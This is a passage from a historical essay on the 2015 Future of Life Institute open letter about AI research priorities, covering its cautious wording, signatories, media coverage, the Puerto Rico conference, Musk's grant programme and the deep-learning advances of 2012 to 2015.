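The letter closes by claiming that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". This addresses doubts like Ng's about whether anyone could work productively on the problem so early, but it commits signatories only to the view that such directions exist. The claim is true if a few of the short-term projects, such as verifying the software of a self-driving car, are ready to start, even if every idea in the long-term half of the attachment is hopeless. The letter also introduces the attachment cautiously, as "many examples" of research that "can help",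 so a signatory need not believe in any particular one.

### What the letter leaves out

The letter makes no forecast and does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "human-level". The signatories don't ask anyone to stop, slow down or regulate anything, and they promise nothing about their own work.

The Future of Life Institute called for bans in other statements. In July 2015 it released a letter in which more than 1,000 scientists and researchers urged an international treaty to ban autonomous weapons, according to WGBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Ten years later it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

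The January 2015 open letter did not discuss long-term AI risk, but the second half of its linked attachment did. Anyone who read only the letter would have had to guess the subject from the signatories' names.

### How a believer and a sceptic could both sign

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI in 2015, had reason to like the letter because it directed readers to research he thought necessary for surviving superintelligence. In *Grants and fundraisers*, Soares (2015) told supporters that MIRI had compiled its technical agenda for the Puerto Rico conference and that the priorities document cited the agenda extensively.

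An early signatory explained why they signed in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*. This researcher thought that AI capable of threatening society was probably "still some way off", and observed that people in the field had been saying it was 30 or 40 years away for the last 30 or 40 years. They considered climate change more pressing. Within AI, they thought autonomous weapons and job losses deserved attention soon, and they signed the letter to draw attention to both.

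People who disagreed about the danger of AI could both sign the letter without misreading it or holding back an objection. Max Tegmark seems to have wanted this. *Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So*, by Dina Bass and Jack Clark (Bloomberg, 4 February 2015), reported that he had circulated the letter to find common ground between two groups of signatories. One group considered superintelligence a serious threat to human existence. The other included Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided coverage of the risks "impugned" the field. For someone with that complaint, a moderate letter from responsible researchers was a defence against bad press, however large or small the danger was.

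The common ground was narrow. In late 2016 Etzioni fell out in public with Russell, the letter's first listed signatory, over the survey that Etzioni had used against Bostrom. In it, 67.5 per cent of researchers expected superintelligence in "more than 25 years", which Etzioni took to mean that they saw no threat in the foreseeable future. But Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried, as he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Worried and unworried people could give the same answer to the survey, and they could also both sign the 2015 letter, so a signature didn't show whether someone was worried.

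### Incompletely theorized agreements

People could sign the letter for different reasons, just as legislators can vote for the same speed limit for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases together. He argued that setting those disagreements aside saves judges time and keeps them from attacking one another's deepest commitments unnecessarily.

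Sunstein was most interested in agreements where people settle a particular case, and the low-level rule that decides it, without sharing a theory. But people may also share a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people still disagree about abortion. Legislators often rely on this second kind of agreement when they create regulators. They ask for "reasonable" rules or "a margin of safety", and officials who took no part in the bargain have to work out what that means.

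Like the request for a margin of safety, the 2015 letter stated a general principle, "robust and beneficial", and left grant committees, supervisors and students to decide what it covered. A request for a million dollars for research on shutdown would have been closer to the kind of agreement Sunstein favours, but it would probably have drawn far fewer signatures. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did this in the attachment, where they turned a quarrel about superintelligence into a list of problems, but the signatures were on the letter itself.

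In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and something urgent needs doing. They warn that a careless agreement may settle on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" when it ought to specify, say, a certification scheme with named safety tests. People then stop arguing openly about principles without getting a policy. The 2015 letter is less exposed to this problem than a policy statement would be, because it came with a list of projects that people could start on. But it fits the urgency condition badly, because the signatories disagreed about whether the long-term problem was urgent.

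Stix and Maas add that nobody works out in advance where such an agreement will break down, but for the letter we can guess. Suppose that five people in the world work on long-term safety, that a sceptic thinks ten would be about right, and that a believer wants a thousand. Both will sign a call for "expanded research", and they will keep agreeing while fewer than ten people work on it. Once there are fifty, the sceptic will think the subject takes up too much talent and the believer will think the work has barely begun, though neither has changed their mind.

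### Counting the signatures

On 11 January 2015, CSER announced more than 70 signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, including Hawking and Musk, who were neither AI scientists nor AI safety researchers. By 14 January there were hundreds, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). There were nearly 7,000 when AAAI printed the letter in the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*. The institute's website later showed 11,251, though the text on the same page still read "over 8,000".

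These totals measure very little. Members of the public could sign online, and the magazine's editor noted that the signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The reporter who wrote Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* had also signed, and told readers where to sign. The list also leaves out people who read the letter and didn't sign it, so 7,000 signatures could represent 93 per cent of 7,500 readers or 1 per cent of 700,000.

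The signing rate can be estimated better for the conference, because the number of participants is known. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*, about 80 people came and "essentially everyone" had signed by the end. But the organisers had chosen the guests, and refusing to sign a mild text is harder among colleagues than on a website.

The first names on the letter are more informative than the total number of signatories. *AI Magazine* printed the earliest signatories in order of signing. After Russell come Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, all members of the 2009 panel, and its two chairs mention that role beside their names. The list doesn't show why people signed, though. Finding out requires asking them, as Struckman and Kupiec (2023) did in *Why They're Worried* with experts who were among the first to sign the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause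 in advanced AI development.

### "Potential pitfalls" in the newspapers

Journalists described the letter in much more alarming terms than it used. For CNET, Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", and described the letter as a pledge to keep AI within humanity's control. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had pledged nothing and asked for more research. IFLScience ran a picture with a caption about preventing "the creation of terminators". Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* summed up the proposal as an attempt to avoid building mechanised Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

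Other reporters confused the letter with its attachment. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed indiscriminate weapons and the loss of control of AI among the letter's concerns, but both come from the attached priorities document. The mistake is forgivable and suggests that some reporters had at least looked at the longer text.

Within days, the letter's backers objected to the press coverage. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused other journalists of lying about it. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed at the attention to superintelligence and said the organisers had wanted to show AI researchers as responsible people. Selman told the magazine that the purpose was to calm the hysteria and raise nearer-term concerns,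 such as a mortgage lender using software to pry into applicants' private data. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and that studying the possibility was a job for "a few people".

Selman's account closely matches the advice of the 2009 subgroup, which wanted scientists to reassure people and turn public attention to shorter-term problems. On his reading, the letter continued that policy, but the press coverage defeated it.

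Popular Science soon updated its article. After Musk announced his gift for research, the writer admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence immediately. The writer had read the letter closely but misjudged the people behind it by taking it at face value. The lurid headlines misdescribed the text but were closer to what some of its organisers feared. The institute doesn't seem to have minded every inaccuracy, since its own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed CNET and the BBC beside Popular Science as sample coverage, without comment.

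The coverage was bad for sceptical signatories, who had agreed to a sentence about pitfalls and could now appear in a story about killer robots. But they could point to the letter's mild wording, which was acceptable to at least some readers who had no sympathy for such fears. Dubhashi and Lappin thought the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small" in the foreseeable future, but they did not object to the letter's request for research. They complained instead that the media had "grossly distorted" the letter.

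### What "skeptics" and "believers" recommended

Four months after the letter, Scott Alexander compared the sceptics with the AI risk movement in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, and concluded that both wanted a little preliminary work and no bans. He was answering articles in which he thought journalists quoted the same few sceptics to show that real experts weren't worried. He found that the sceptics kept arguing that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demands to ban AI research were foolish. Alexander agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

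His best example is Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and another early signatory. LeCun was perhaps the most vocal sceptic, and said the singularity was so far off that "we can write science fiction about it". But he also said people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and distant, much as bioethics panels had met before genetic engineering was widely used.

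Alexander thought the serious dispute between the two camps was over whether people could safely leave the problem until it arrived. If AI might improve too fast for anyone to react, people have to prepare beforehand. He saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions on the subject had understood this possibility or the technical work on it. He thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help with the post, so he was hardly a neutral observer. His finding is still useful because it shows that the sceptics had agreed to a small amount of research but had largely missed the argument for doing it quickly.

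### Does an easy signature show anything?

One could object that a text which almost anyone can sign is no evidence of acceptance. Some invented numbers show how strong the objection is. Suppose that 10 per cent of researchers consider loss of control a serious danger, and that 90 per cent of them would sign the mild letter, as would 80 per cent of everyone else. The share of worried people among the signatories is then

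0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) ≈ 11 per cent,

which is barely more than the 10 per cent in the field as a whole. Now take a blunt text on human extinction that 60 per cent of the worried would sign and 2 per cent of the rest. The share becomes

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.018) ≈ 77 per cent.

A signature on the blunt text reveals far more about what the signatory thinks, but only about 8 per cent of researchers sign it, compared with 81 per cent for the mild one. A drafter who wants as many eminent signatories as possible has to accept learning little about their fears.

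A signature can still matter to other people, even if it reveals nothing about the signatory's beliefs. A doctoral student who wants to work on shutdown has to know that supervisors and future employers won't laugh, whether or not they fear AI themselves. In a passage Alexander quotes, Russell reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously. If he was right, some researchers had been keeping quiet, and a letter with the president of AAAI near the top of its list of signatories made it less risky to speak.

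MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), a July message to supporters, lists signs that the field was changing. AAAI had held its first workshop on safety and ethics, the IJCAI and NIPS conferences were about to hold their first sessions on AI safety, and MIRI was discussing funding with the US National Science Foundation. MIRI had good reason to present the year as a success, however, and not all of these signs can be credited to the letter. The signatory who wrote for The Conversation in January was already advertising a first workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's conference later that month, so the organisers must have planned it before the letter came out. The IJCAI and NIPS sessions are better evidence of the letter's influence, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity and money that arrived around the same time.

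Discussing AI risk could still draw personal attacks after the 2015 letter. Etzioni and Bostrom had both signed it, but in his 2016 article against Bostrom, Etzioni quoted an anonymous Fellow of AAAI who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised by email, and then again in MIT Technology Review.

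## Invitations, messengers and money

The organisers chose the roughly 80 people who spent a long weekend in San Juan before the 2015 letter became public. A well-chosen guest list, famous supporters and the prospect of a grant can each produce agreement without any change in wording or evidence, and the letter had all three by the end of January 2015.

### Hosts, guests and rules

The conference's official title was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee. They included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel; Russell and his co-author Norvig, who directed research at Google; and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. Only Tegmark and the economist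 Erik Brynjolfsson came from outside the field. With these hosts, the meeting would have looked to an AI researcher like an ordinary professional event.

The money came from people who worried about human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the conference, according to a post that month from CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge. He had also helped to found the Future of Life Institute and CSER, which organised the conference.

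By a rough count, a fifth of the 79 people named in a group photograph worked for the institute, CSER, MIRI or Bostrom's group in Oxford. The others included Mitchell and Dietterich from the 2009 panel, Google's general counsel, several economists, Elon Musk, and Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularised the word "singularity". In *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, Tegmark said, "These are not people who are usually in the same room." Someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

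The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. This was stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. Sceptics could admit to some worry without newspapers reporting it. The rule also means that most of what outsiders know about the mood at the meeting comes from the organisers.

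The organisers led up to the contentious subject gradually. Saturday began with an introductory talk on each of four themes, and the first full session, held that evening, was about how to reap AI's economic benefits without harming workers. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Mitchell and others discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organisers asked them to leave machines' goals and ethics until four o'clock, when the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, Yudkowsky joined the panel, and a banquet by the beach followed. Monday morning was for law and ethics.

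Tegmark said that by the time Bostrom's session started, people were ready to listen to each other. The priorities document follows much the same order as the timetable, with economics at the start and superintelligence in the second half. Russell had already spoken about the long-term future on Saturday morning, so the organisers weren't hiding the subject. But they had applied the framing to the timetable as well as the text, so it is hard to separate the effect of who attended from the effect of how the ideas were presented.

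### How a guest list produces agreement

Suppose that organisers invite 100 AI researchers, 30 of whom already think safety research is worthwhile. People who find the subject silly are less likely to give up a weekend just after New Year, so say that 80 per cent of the supporters accept but only 20 per cent of the doubters. Then 24 supporters and 14 doubters turn up. The share of supporters has risen from 30 per cent of those invited to 63 per cent of those attending, although nobody has changed their mind. Being outnumbered by colleagues makes it even harder for the doubters to refuse to sign a mild letter.

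Distinguishing this from persuasion would have required asking the guests the same questions before and after the weekend. The New Yorker mentions a survey in Puerto Rico about when a machine might reason as well as a person, but a single survey can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

Selection could explain the near-unanimity in San Juan, but hundreds of people had signed by 14 January, and they could not all have been there. The members of the 2009 panel had also been selected, by Horvitz, yet they did not call for an urgent research programme. The presence of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2015 may have mattered more, because they could answer the AI researchers, who in 2009 had discussed outsiders' fears among themselves.

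### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 The Independent published an article by Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* had just come out, and they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history", as quoted on a University of Nottingham blog. By the following January, Russell and Tegmark were writing in milder language about tractable problems in verification.

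Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. He had set out to write about every threat to humanity's existence, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he made it a separate book. He told The New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the field of AI risk, and that academics stayed away because they didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot" types.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He made his remark about summoning the demon in October, and Hawking gave his BBC interview in December. By then, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the two men and Bostrom's book had the media "buzzing with concerns". Reporters often group Bill Gates with them, but he didn't speak up until late January 2015, about two weeks after the letter,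 so he can't have influenced its first signatories.

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019) uses the term "expanding experts" for people who have real authority in one field and use it to speak about another. The paper traces their statements from 2014 to 2018 into government policy documents in Europe, Britain and the United States, and finds that experts were largely absent from these debates. This account fits Hawking, Musk and Gates well, but not the 2015 letter, which opened with the names of AI researchers. The conference gave the cause messengers whom other AI researchers could not dismiss as amateurs.

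### Ten million dollars

On 15 January 2015 Musk announced that he would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The institute's announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), repeats the claim that this agreement prompted the donation. But Musk must have been worried already, since he had issued warnings for months, advised CSER, and had just spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion. The letter probably gave him respectable people to fund.

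The press was as excited about the gift as it had been about the letter. One headline was socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

The institute invited proposals for $6 million of the money and published a longer document on research priorities to guide applicants. Nearly 300 applied. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had recently made AI risk a priority, judged that Musk's money could not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute announced 37 projects and planned to award them about $7 million over up to three years. It held back the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising.

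About a fifth of the $7 million went to existing organisations concerned with human extinction. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts the funding for a new research centre at $1.5 million, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names the recipients as Bostrom's institute and CSER. The other 36 projects received an average of about $150,000 each. Heather Roff, who had spoken about law and ethics in San Juan, received $136,000 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that Katja Grace's forecasting project received $49,310, which helped to pay for one part-time researcher.

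Most of the money was for technical work. Several teams, including Russell's, wanted to build machines that learn people's preferences by watching them. Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, proposed robots that explain their decisions. Dietterich's project was about "unknown unknowns". He wanted a system to behave cautiously when it meets something its designers never thought of. Early AI had dealt with problems such as chess, where the program has complete information, and from the 1980s researchers used probability for things a program knows it is unsure of. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, the only one of the six examples in the institute's announcement that mentions superintelligence.

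The announcement cites the concerns of Gates, Musk and Hawking as a sign of growing interest. It came out the week a new Terminator film opened, and it quotes Tegmark as saying that the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues. The institute was using its famous supporters while distancing itself from the Terminator image that many readers associated with them.

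Several guests from San Juan won grants, including Russell, Dietterich, Francesca Rossi, Roff and Grace. Russell and Rossi had also sat on the organising committee. Open Philanthropy thought the reviewers had judged proposals on quality and favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety groups. But it had helped fund the competition, and its adviser Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was one of the reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the priorities document and helped to run the competition, later went to work at Open Philanthropy.

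### Did the money follow the framing?

Musk's money can't explain signatures that people gave before he announced it, unless they expected it. Some may have, since they had just heard Musk, a very rich man, describe his fears about AI at a conference on research priorities. But the grants were small. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) notes that many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a graduate student to cost. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the grants were hardly worth the work of applying. The president of AAAI is unlikely to have signed for such sums.

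The competition's funding attracted nearly 300 applicants, who had to explain how their plans would make AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy called it the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject. Two years later, Open Philanthropy had grown more concerned that some proposals addressed safety only in name and that the researchers were doing what they would have done anyway.

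Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had described fears about superintelligence as problems in computer science, and some computer scientists now described problems they already worked on as safety problems. The number of safety projects after 2015 therefore overstates how many people had started to think about anything new. Bostrom told The New Yorker he feared that researchers' new interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars would "swallow up" the longer-term concerns, though he allowed that building bridges might be useful.

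Some funding followed the letter. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. This is fairly good evidence that the framing could attract public money without a billionaire's backing, although Open Philanthropy was unsure whether its own grant competition, which used Musk's money, had played a part. Open Philanthropy also reported that the grants had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and thought the competition had made safety research look more legitimate.

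### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why the US government takes up some issues and ignores others that are just as serious. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent streams: problems, solutions and politics. Problems come to people's attention through crises, statistics or publicity. Specialists develop solutions, often years before anyone wants them, and the ones that survive are those that other specialists find feasible and acceptable. Politics includes elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. An issue reaches the agenda when the streams meet, usually briefly, and someone Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur is ready to connect them.

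The theory fits January 2015 well. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had put the problem in the newspapers. MIRI and Russell had worked on solutions, and the priorities document presented them in a form the field found acceptable. The leadership of a profession can stand in for politics. Dietterich was president of AAAI, Rossi was president of the international joint conference on AI, and both came to San Juan. Tegmark and Tallinn were the entrepreneurs.

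In 2009 there had also been publicity, from Kurzweil and his followers, and a sympathetic president, Horvitz, but there was no list of projects and nobody to pay for them. If Kingdon is right, neither the framing nor outside pressure would have been enough alone, so they aren't competing explanations. But his theory can be made to fit almost any success afterwards. It was also designed for governments, which have to decide what to vote on. A profession has no single agenda, and its members can ignore a letter without consequence.

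### Epistemic communities

In a 1992 article, Peter Haas, another political scientist, argued that governments that don't understand a problem often listen to an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise in the subject. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where ecologists with a common view of the problem won influence inside governments that otherwise got on badly with each other.

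The signatories of the 2015 letter don't meet this definition. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts the letter among the achievements of a single "AI community", but the signatories disagreed about whether capable machines would escape control, which is the sort of causal belief that Haas thought members must share. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues shared such beliefs and had a policy, but they lacked recognised expertise in AI, as Bostrom's complaint about cranks implies. In San Juan they met established AI researchers, and the letter drew on both the theory of Bostrom's group and the researchers' professional authority.

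Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues later studied what the first group grew into. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Ahmed and colleagues use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas, to mean people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take career advice from the same network, join an AI company and spend the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The community's ideas spread well beyond it because members go on to work in companies, universities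 and policy organisations.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some outsiders get involved simply because they want funding. Computer science professors, she said, took money from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried to buy out a term's teaching, without looking into the ideas behind it. She had also met people who disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. She criticised forum users who advised one another to play down their links to effective altruism.

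Ahmed is a critic of this community, and she and her colleagues studied it when it was far larger and richer than in 2015, so their findings can't establish why anyone signed the letter. They do make it more plausible that money and social contact can bring people into a field before they share its beliefs. The 2015 grants are a small example. By Open Philanthropy's count, eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway, and most of the rest went to people outside it. The grant competition lacked the secrecy that Ahmed criticises, since the institute named Musk and Open Philanthropy as the funders.

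### Did the celebrities put researchers off?

Hawking and Musk arguably made endorsement harder, because researchers dislike hearing about the dangers of their own work from a physicist or the head of a rocket company. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told The New Yorker that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early", and Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". BBC News' *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* contrasted Gates with the more optimistic Horvitz, who ran research at the company Gates had founded.

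Researchers also had a practical reason for resentment. AI had already been through "winters", periods when investors withdrew because the field had not kept its promises. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. They said hype might harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than it could deliver. Yet many admitted to exaggerating a little to win funds, and some tailored their proposals to what governments wanted to pay for.

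The same is true of the letter. Etzioni resented the coverage and signed anyway, and Selman presented the letter as a way to calm people down. Researchers who think Hawking is wrong have more reason to speak than researchers nobody has asked. The warnings therefore seem to have put researchers off the belief while making silence awkward, and that awkwardness could lead even those who were put off to sign. In 2009 reassurance had been enough to get researchers to speak, but by 2015 they also had a moderate text to sign.

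The organisers themselves gave the celebrities little credit. The CRASSH post, published the week the letter came out, cites deep learning, better speech and image recognition, and more capable robots and self-driving cars as the reasons all this was happening now. It mentions Hawking only near the end, in a passage about human-level AI, which it puts decades or possibly centuries away.

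## What AI could do in 2009 and in 2015

Bart Selman co-chaired the 2009 panel and, according to Ju (2015) in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, also helped write the 2015 letter, so he was well placed to notice if progress in AI changed researchers' minds. In his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, he gives reasons why "a good fraction" of AI researchers had come to feel differently since the panel met. The reasons are all developments within the field, and he doesn't list Hawking, Musk or Bostrom's book among them.

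### Selman's reasons

Selman's main reason was that machines had at last begun to perceive. For fifty years, researchers had written programs that reason, search and plan, assuming that the programs would "somehow" get a description of their surroundings, but nothing supplied one. Selman said that the self-driving car Stanley, built by a team under his fellow panel member Sebastian Thrun, drove around "blind" in 2005. Once a machine can turn a camera image into a list of objects, the older programs can use that list, so one advance in perception improves many techniques at once. He gave the example of RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. A robot would learn from video what people were doing, anticipate what they would do next, and use existing planning methods to string together hundreds of actions.

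Much of the improvement came from deep learning, in which a program adjusts the connections between many layers of simple units until they give the right answers. Selman pointed out that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had lacked only computing power and data, by several orders of magnitude. He took this as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", which is roughly that AI improves as computers do, so progress doesn't have to wait for new ideas.

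Selman added that the field had not predicted this success and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he recalled that people had thought artificial neurons too simplistic compared with real ones. The surprise strengthens the case for new evidence, because the panel's comfort in 2009 depended on its members' sense of how fast their field was moving. People who have just failed to predict such a large advance have reason to trust that sense less.

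Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale that Selman said the field had never seen. In 2009, by contrast, he and Horvitz had written of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and said that AI scientists themselves found its pace somewhat disappointing. But the two chairs had also noticed that AI systems were going into use faster than before.

The slides also list what machines still couldn't do. One example, which Selman credited to Etzioni, is a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person sees at once that "it" refers to the table. The grammar also allows "it" to refer to the ball, so a program has to know something about balls and flimsy tables to choose the right reading, and it was an open question whether any program could.

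### Images, speech and video games

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people have sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, researchers competed each year on a part of it with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program got five guesses at each new image, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. The 2010 winner used older methods, in which people decide beforehand what a program should measure in an image, and its error rate was 28.2 per cent. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep network that learned from the pixels what to look for, and won with an error rate of 16.4 per cent. By 2014 the winning error rate was 6.7 per cent, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

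A trained person names the object in a picture wrongly about 5 per cent of the time. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records that a network first did better in 2015, and that the organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017. Marking where the object was, as well as naming it, was harder, and the best entry in 2014 still failed a quarter of the time.

Speech recognition improved at about the same time. A conventional system cuts a recording into very short frames, estimates which sound the speaker is making in each, and looks for the words that best fit the sequence. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported results from groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM that had used a deep network to estimate the sounds. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, this cut the share of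 wrong words from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. To do as well, researchers using the older method had to combine several systems and train them on nearly seven times as much speech. The gain was smaller on some tasks, such as broadcast news, where IBM's error rate fell from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a good system got 43 per cent of the words in Switchboard wrong in 1995, and that the best got 19.3 per cent wrong in 2000. In figures that Hinton and colleagues collected in 2012, a conventional system with 2,000 hours of training data still got 17.1 per cent wrong on a test from the 2000 evaluation. So when the panel met at Asilomar in 2009, speech recognition had improved very little in almost a decade, and "somewhat disappointing" was a fair description. The new method had its first successes that same year,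 on a smaller set of recordings. By May 2015 IBM's error was down to 8.0 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for people.

Errors on Switchboard had more than halved between 1995 and 2000, but that progress prompted no open letter. After 2012, for the first time, much the same method worked on pictures, sound and then games.

The games were DeepMind's work. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that learned to play seven old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick moves. Nobody told it what a ball or a submarine was. The program looks at the last four frames and gives each possible move a value, which is its estimate of the points it will collect if it makes that move and plays well afterwards. The estimates should satisfy

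value of a move = points gained now + γ × value of the best next move,

where γ is a little below 1, so that later points count for slightly less. Suppose the program values a move at 8. It makes the move, breaks a brick for 1 point, and values the best next move at 10. If γ is 0.99, the right-hand side comes to 10.9. The program's estimate was too low, so it adjusts its network to bring the 8 closer to 10.9.

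At first it moves at random. It keeps the last million frames in memory and learns from random samples of them, because neighbouring frames are too alike to teach it much. After ten million frames of training on each game, it had these average scores:

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
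| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program beat the expert at three games and lost badly at three others, which need long-term strategy. On 25 February 2015, Kumaran and Hassabis announced a stronger version in *From Pixels to Actions*. It beat earlier methods at 43 of 49 games, and at more than half of them it reached over 75 per cent of a professional player's level. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce behind the wall. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell said of DeepMind's program in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

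The stronger version came out about six weeks after the letter. IBM's speech result and the first network to beat people on ImageNet came later in 2015. The early signatories could have known about the seven games, though DeepMind's founders, who had helped to organise the conference, may have told some of them more. They could also have known about *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case et al., 2014), which reported a record on the full Switchboard test in December, a few weeks before the conference. Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, was a co-author.

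### Sooner, or more dangerous?

The probability of catastrophe, *p*, can be split into two factors:

*p* = *a* × *q*.

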